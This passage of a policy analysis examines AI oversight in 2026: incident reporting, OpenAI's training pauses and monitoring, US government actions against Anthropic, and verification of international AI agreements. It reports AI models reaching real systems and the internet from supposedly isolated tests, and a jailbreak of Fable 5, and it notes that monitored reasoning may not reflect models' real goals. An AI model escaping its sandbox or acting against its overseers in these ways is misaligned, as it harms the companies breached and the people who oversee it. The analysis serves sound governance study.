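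California's law, SB 53, is narrower still. A developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if somebody is injured or killed. State officials said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet this threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). To OpenAI's credit, it then asked California to strengthen the law, Chen reported in August (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

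Companies can also fail to report incidents because they haven't noticed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage flagged, and might overlook the same things again.

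GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers. Several places had mandatory reporting, but it didn't reveal the incidents. As a result, nobody can tell from official reports how often such incidents happen, and a company that discloses more will look worse than one that keeps quiet.

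### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has gone further than any other leading company in stopping its own work. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

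OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Automated detectors now watch the models' internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators for a more thorough check. Staff should get an alert within 30 minutes, and if they can't rule out a real problem in another 30, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. Part of the system reads the models' written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the models' real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk.

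The new controls didn't prevent another failure. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In a November post, "Managing frontier AI risk", it said that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

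OpenAI gave up training time in these pauses, which together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, though the August pause covered only some of its training. The monitoring may be more convincing evidence of restraint, because OpenAI pays for it every day, including when nobody is writing about an accident. A company that cared only about speed would probably have fixed the specific flaw and carried on.

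It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its earlier promise, made in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August some Astra training continued under OpenAI's strictest security rules while other work stayed paused. Whether this kept the promise depends on the adequacy of those rules, which OpenAI itself judged. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

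OpenAI chose when to pause, which work to exempt and when to resume, and the public knows this mainly from OpenAI. The pauses show some restraint, but outsiders can't check how much. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That may be true, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a reason not to take the company's word for it either.

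OpenAI now also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Anthropic's risk report has a similar structure, and the company published much of it, so METR could say which steps of the argument it accepted and which it didn't. A safety case that only the developer reads can still improve the developer's decisions, but outsiders still have to take the developer's word that the system is safe.

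### Would an overseer have done better?

None of this evidence compares developers with the people who might replace or supervise them. It helps estimate p in the inequality for judging oversight, the chance that a developer fails dangerously, but is much less useful for estimating d, the share of those failures that an enforcer would prevent. A fair test would assign independent inspectors to some companies and let similar companies keep choosing and paying their own. The researchers in Gujarat did this with pollution auditors, but nobody has done it with AI developers.

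Governments' known record in the same incidents is mixed. California had a reporting law, but it didn't cover the Hugging Face breach. Britain's AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own hacking tests. A public body with expert staff and no product to sell can therefore have trouble controlling a model too, which is a reason not to assume that a government laboratory would be safer.

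The fourth Anthropic incident is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Anthropic's own search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR had no power to punish anyone and hadn't yet seen the transcripts, but preparing for its review made Anthropic look again.

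## How the US government has used its power over AI companies

Most plans for restraining AI developers rely on a government to do it. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, blacklisted the company as a risk to military supplies, and reportedly asked several developers to stop a line of research. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so officials used older laws written for other purposes or asked for voluntary cooperation.

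### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order set up a review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, uses classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

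Taking part is voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order, though voluntary, set up a substantial system for examining models before release, which this administration had not done before.

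According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss a dangerous model if a developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

A company that takes part gets little protection. Keeping the benchmarks classified makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA applies the same threshold to everyone. Under Section 5(c), nobody has a right to enforce the order in court. A developer's main protection is therefore its freedom to refuse to take part, which only helps if officials don't punish refusal by other means.

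### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities but fewer safeguards, to a limited group. Officials had told the company that this would be the first test of the new order, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, although agencies had until 1 August to design the review.

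On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign person access to either model without an export licence. The ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign users, so it switched both models off worldwide.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which partly owns Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic confirmed this in a later statement, summarised in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A senior administration official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls. The administration said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, and that Anthropic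 had dismissed the first warnings. A person close to Anthropic disputed this, saying that executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, as narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the jailbroken model found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if officials withdrew every model with such a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

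The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and both come from parties with an interest in defending their own actions. But an emergency order can be right even if the danger turns out to be small. Suppose a shutdown costs the company and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious jailbreak would cause $1 billion of damage each day the model stayed online. Officials should then order the shutdown if they think there is more than a 5% chance that the jailbreak is serious. They might well think so after a warning from a company with Amazon's expertise.

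Suppose two days of testing lower that chance to 1%. Keeping the model off for another 16 days would cost $800 million and prevent only $160 million of expected damage. An emergency power should therefore expire within days unless officials produce better evidence.

The real shutdown ended through negotiation. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the letter, the government lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

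These measures are sensible, and other developers could copy them. But Anthropic agreed to them while the government was keeping its best products off the market and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The review that Trump had called voluntary on 2 June was hard to refuse by the end of the month.

### Export law and the limits on GPT-5.6

The Commerce Department based its letter on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains why this was new:

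- The department may have been treating an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one.
- It applied a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to every foreigner in the world.

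Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. But lawsuits are a poor check on such a short-lived order, because officials can withdraw it before a judge rules and use the same legal theory again.

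OpenAI accepted similar limits on GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Mayer Brown, which describes the release without naming the developer, quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. OpenAI may have thought the precaution wise, but a competitor had just lost its best models for two weeks, so OpenAI's agreement doesn't show that it felt free to refuse.

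### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had started months earlier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

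The Pentagon argued that the president and military commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. This is a reasonable demand from a buyer, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives and soldiers need to know that their equipment will work. Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the Pentagon but could refuse to sell Claude for uses it thought unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

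On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and that the military couldn't do without it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even non-military business. On 3 March he formally designated the company under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

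### Two courts, two answers

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. On 27 August, she ruled that all three were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

Her ruling relied heavily on how little evidence the government had. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it can't reach a model once it has delivered it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before use. The government's only remaining argument was that officials could no longer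 trust a company that had criticised them in the press. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

Lin also found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had broken the statute he relied on. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers. The government had partly retreated by then. According to Lawfare, its lawyer had told her that the ban on all business with contractors was no longer in the case.

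Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, defended the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty of depending on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes boots should be unable to use Claude for its accounts.

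The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation as case No. 26-1049. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed its use in an operation overseas. Katsas took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the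 secretary.

Lin had treated two similar incidents as minor. One involved a commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. So the two courts disagreed about how far to defer to officials, as well as about the law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her distinction is useful because a buyer can't plan for a flaw that a saboteur hides, but can plan for limits written into the contract, as Anthropic's were. The majority could answer that a refusal in the middle of a battle is dangerous whatever the supplier's motive. But if that danger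 is enough to justify a designation, officials can blacklist almost any supplier whose terms they dislike.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law guards against | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate it |
| Decision | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |
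| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Officials acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair process | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Later appeals | In August the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

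The different wording may explain part of the split, because a supplier fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary". But the wording can't explain why the two courts also disagreed about free speech.

Anthropic argued in its petition for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November. For now the military can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling prevents the wider bans.

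Anthropic could afford to sue in two courts at once, but it told Lin that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Trade groups told her that other contractors feared similar treatment. A smaller company might have accepted the Pentagon's terms without suing, so counting lawsuits is a poor way to estimate how often officials make such threats.

### The NSA's request

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and that it wanted any later work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request by the next day, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

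VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company had paused. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

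The request had a strong justification. Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and military messages, and replacing it takes years. The companies themselves had raised the matter with the government, and the NSA has more codebreaking expertise than any other federal agency.

But the NSA is also a spy agency, and a weakness in encryption is valuable to it until foreign governments fix it. If the only researchers on the subject worked closely with the NSA, the agency could learn of weaknesses before the public did. Its conduct so far is mildly reassuring. It warned the public sooner than the companies expected and then issued guidance on moving to stronger encryption, which helps defenders everywhere, including foreign ones.

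VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's caution. If he is right, developers already face something close to licensing despite section 3(c), without published standards or a way to appeal. He doesn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA stopped something dangerous or mistreated a company.

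### Bad officials or missing laws?

Some people conclude from these cases that officials will abuse power over AI companies and should therefore have less of it. The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that warned of state control through government shareholdings, calls for limits on government. It also joined civil-liberties groups in a brief supporting Anthropic, listed in the docket of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On this view, a licensing law could make matters worse. An official who wanted to punish a company could withhold approval on technical grounds, where judges usually defer to the agency, instead of having to stretch the meaning of a procurement law.

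Supporters of licensing can reply that officials improvised because Congress had given them no suitable law. A government that learns of a dangerous model will act, and in June the closest thing officials had to a suitable law was a set of export rules that didn't mention AI models of this kind. A statute written for this purpose could specify what evidence officials need and how long an emergency order lasts.

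The record supports each side in part:

| Action | Legal basis | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos letter | Export law, in a new use | The letter, but the government withdrew it after 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | A request | Nothing |
| Pentagon designations | Two supply-chain laws | Both, with opposite results |
| Cryptography pause | A reported request | Nothing |

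Legislation alone isn't enough. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to consult officials, find that no milder measure would do, and notify Congress. He announced the punishment first and did the paperwork afterwards, and it took a court 27 days to stop him. The D.C. Circuit then showed how far judges may defer to a secretary who cites national security, even when he applies a law written for a different danger.

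The safeguards still mattered because they imposed specific duties on Hegseth, which Judge Lin could find he had neglected. OpenAI and the NSA left no comparable record for a court to review. Informal requests are the hardest use of power to check, and companies have little reason to complain if they expect to need the same officials' goodwill for their next model.

Cato and the supporters of licensing could therefore agree on part of a remedy, since limits on government also have to be laws. If Congress creates a process for blocking dangerous models, it could make that process the only one. It could bar officials from using export or procurement law to stop a domestic release, and require them to record and later publish any request to delay a model. Without these limits, a new licensing power would add to the old ones, and an official who couldn't meet its standard of evidence could go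 back to writing letters. An exclusive process would lower both q, the chance of abuse, and A, the harm from it, in the inequality for judging oversight, while an additional power could raise both.

Under this remedy, a danger that Congress didn't foresee might fall outside the new process, leaving officials with no quick way to act. Congress could add a short emergency power for such cases, but the Fable case shows that even 18 days gives the government a great deal of bargaining power over a company.

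### What one administration can show

All of this happened within about nine months, under one president, and the best-documented cases concern one company. The cases also aren't independent, because the officials who sent the June letter already distrusted Anthropic. We can't infer from them how often a typical government would abuse its power over AI.

Earlier administrations also applied old laws to new technology, though usually in a different way. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for mobilising industry, to make developers report their largest training runs. In January 2025 his Commerce Department published a rule extending export controls to some model weights. The rule applied to every company and gave companies four months to comply with most of it.

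The government has applied such rules to individuals too. In the early 1990s the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish an encryption program. He sued in 1995 and won in two courts, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. Other administrations have therefore stretched old laws too, but these earlier cases don't show that they would publicly punish a named critic, which is a separate abuse.

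Evidence from the United States is also of little use for judging countries with weaker courts, where Anthropic might have had no judge like Lin to turn to, or countries whose regulators are more independent of politicians.

A single case can still refute the assumption that officials will use their power over AI companies only for safety. Brennan and Buchanan advised writing rules that hold up even when a bad official applies them, and legislators can now test their drafts against a real example. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act early in 2027, most of its measures would take effect after an 18-month delay, in the second half of 2028, while Trump was still president. His successor would take over a few months later, so supporters of the act would have to trust both presidents.

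## Whether rival states can check each other's compliance

A law that binds American developers depends on American officials. A pause, or chip monitoring that crosses borders, also depends on the United States and China, which don't trust each other. Neither wants to hold back alone, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that an agreement could depend on verification, meaning checks that don't rely on the other side's word. Governments have used verification for other weapons, with widely varying results.

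### Germs, missiles and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian agency called Biopreparat, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, the next step was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments understood the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

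The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much more checking. American and Soviet inspectors counted the other country's missiles, watched crews destroy them and at first made up to 20 short-notice visits a year. For 13 years, American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray what left the factory. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

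Inspectors who see only what a government declares can miss a weapons programme, as they did in Iraq. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. In other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere, thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb. The agency uncovered the programme after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave it far wider access. In 1997 the IAEA approved stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries now apply the protocol, but no country has to accept it.

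These cases probably make inspection look more effective than it is. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the missiles, and a leader who planned to cheat would have been less likely to let Americans station inspectors outside his missile factory. Still, both the Soviet germ programme and the Iraqi bomb programme grew in places that inspectors had no right to enter.

States must also be able to use a right of entry in practice. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but no member has ever requested one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty gives a weaker formal right, because the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory.

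### What satellites showed at Horinger

A large AI data centre is hard to disguise because it gives off so much heat, whereas a germ-weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper relies on a single study, in which software recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones.

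In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Cottier and Bye used commercial satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to show how much outsiders can learn about a single site. From the type, size and number of cooling units on four buildings, they estimated that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts. They worked out which buildings were running from water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears in the images where fans were moving. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

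The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The interval is wide, but a site anywhere within it could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in two to eight hours, so inspectors would need to visit regardless. The uncertainty would matter more if China declared 50,000 H100-equivalents there, because inspectors couldn't disprove that figure from the images.

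Construction also gives rival states a long warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later.

But nobody was hiding Horinger, and Epoch AI also used company documents and a local government announcement that a secret project wouldn't publish. Counting a whole country's data centres is harder still. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their firm sells its own estimate, so it has a reason to stress how bad the others are.

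States could also check compliance through the chip supply chain. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the chips' parts. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track almost every new chip through these companies, or stop production if tracking failed.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a state would need only a small fraction of them for a secret project.

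### Small sites and small experiments

The signs that give away a large data centre disappear as sites get smaller. This table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would take to reach 10²⁴ operations if its chips ran at full speed:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | A little over a day |
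| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit as low as the draft's. A state that deliberately hides a site can keep a larger one secret. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A state might also try to hide a site under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether underwater data centres could be large enough to train frontier models, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

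Hidden training sites become harder to find each year, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the compute limit, but each time they lowered it, inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of verification do. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants a treaty, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

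A ban on research into better algorithms would be even harder to check. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually have to run bigger, more visible tests.

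Human sources could fill some of the gap, as Pasechnik did. Scher suggests large rewards for whistleblowers, and asylum for them and their families. His model is an American programme that pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected for financial crimes and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an informant would risk prosecution for spying and might be unable to leave. AI could also reduce the number of potential informants, because a project in which AI systems did most of the research would employ fewer people.

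Several imperfect methods can still deter cheating. Suppose satellites, electricity records and informants each have a 40% chance of exposing a secret project in time. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. An underground site with its own generator might evade both satellites and electricity records, leaving only the informants' 40% chance. That still exceeds the 28% needed to deter the less worried government in the earlier example of a secret project, although a government that valued winning more would be harder to deter.

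### Checking what declared chips do

Finding a data centre doesn't show whether its operator is breaking the rules. A banned missile has no civilian use, but the same chips can process customers' queries during the day and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors at Votkinsk faced a similar problem because permitted and banned missiles looked alike, but they could use X-rays to tell the missiles apart. X-rays can't show what a chip is calculating.

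Rival states could monitor each other's data centres by measuring their electricity use. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power data alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody had published the rate of false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026, makes some progress with a test that catches most long training runs within a day, even when somebody is trying to defeat it.

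Inspectors could also ask the operator to repeat a sample of its declared work and compare the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, but assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks. The measuring equipment is an obvious target, so inspectors will worry that a device supplied by the host gives false readings. If the device is foreign, the host will worry that it is stealing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides must trust, though it covers only clusters that inspectors already know about.

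If other checks leave doubts, inspectors can have the chips switched off and verify that they stay off, which is far easier than working out what the chips are doing. But this would also stop legitimate work, so governments are more likely to accept a treaty if inspectors can verify how chips are used while they keep running. On-site inspection is possible now, but Ansari finds that many of the other tools a treaty would need most are the least developed.

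### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a cheater needs, once it starts cheating, to gain a decisive advantage. In nuclear policy it usually means the time a country needs to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials said the 2015 nuclear agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, settling the dispute under the agreement could take up to 24 days, which would still have left other governments many months to respond.

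Detection has to come well before the end of the breakout time because governments also need to confirm what they have found and act on it:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to stop the project < breakout time

As an invented example, suppose a decisive AI system takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the cheater can use it as soon as training ends. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about 580 days. If spies find the site after a year, and governments take another 90 days to confirm the finding and stop the project, they stop it about four months before training would have finished. But if better algorithms cut the required compute to a third, training takes only 193 days, and the same response comes more than eight months after the system is ready.

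A large declared site could be even more dangerous. With 100,000 H100s, the original training run would take 58 days. Power monitoring might expose it on the first day, but the run would still finish before a 90-day dispute ended. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A treaty that permitted such sites would therefore have to let inspectors cut the power before the dispute was settled. Countries would have to trust the inspectors more, because cutting the power could also shut down hospitals and banks that used the same data centre.

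The IAEA can plan its inspections around known quantities. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month. AI has no equivalent, because nobody knows how much compute would give a country a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025), lists as open research questions how long an actor would need to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI ability.

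Barnett and Scher also point out that if countries restrain each other by threatening sabotage, their projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival spies to see what is happening. A project that protected its model weights perfectly might therefore alarm its rival.

Detecting a violation early doesn't help if the response fails to stop it. In 1992 IAEA analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Threats, negotiations and a 1994 agreement failed to prevent the country's first nuclear test in 2006.

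False alarms can be as dangerous as missed violations. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, partly because of intelligence that turned out to be wrong. Under the draft AI treaty, a government could likewise attack based on its own evidence.

Screening for small sites would raise many false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. If the world had 20,000 innocent sites and only two secret projects, a method that wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent sites would raise 200 false alarms. Inspectors could clear most of these with a visit, but a government without access would have to guess which flagged sites were secret projects.

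### The 2026 talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. They have not agreed to any inspections.

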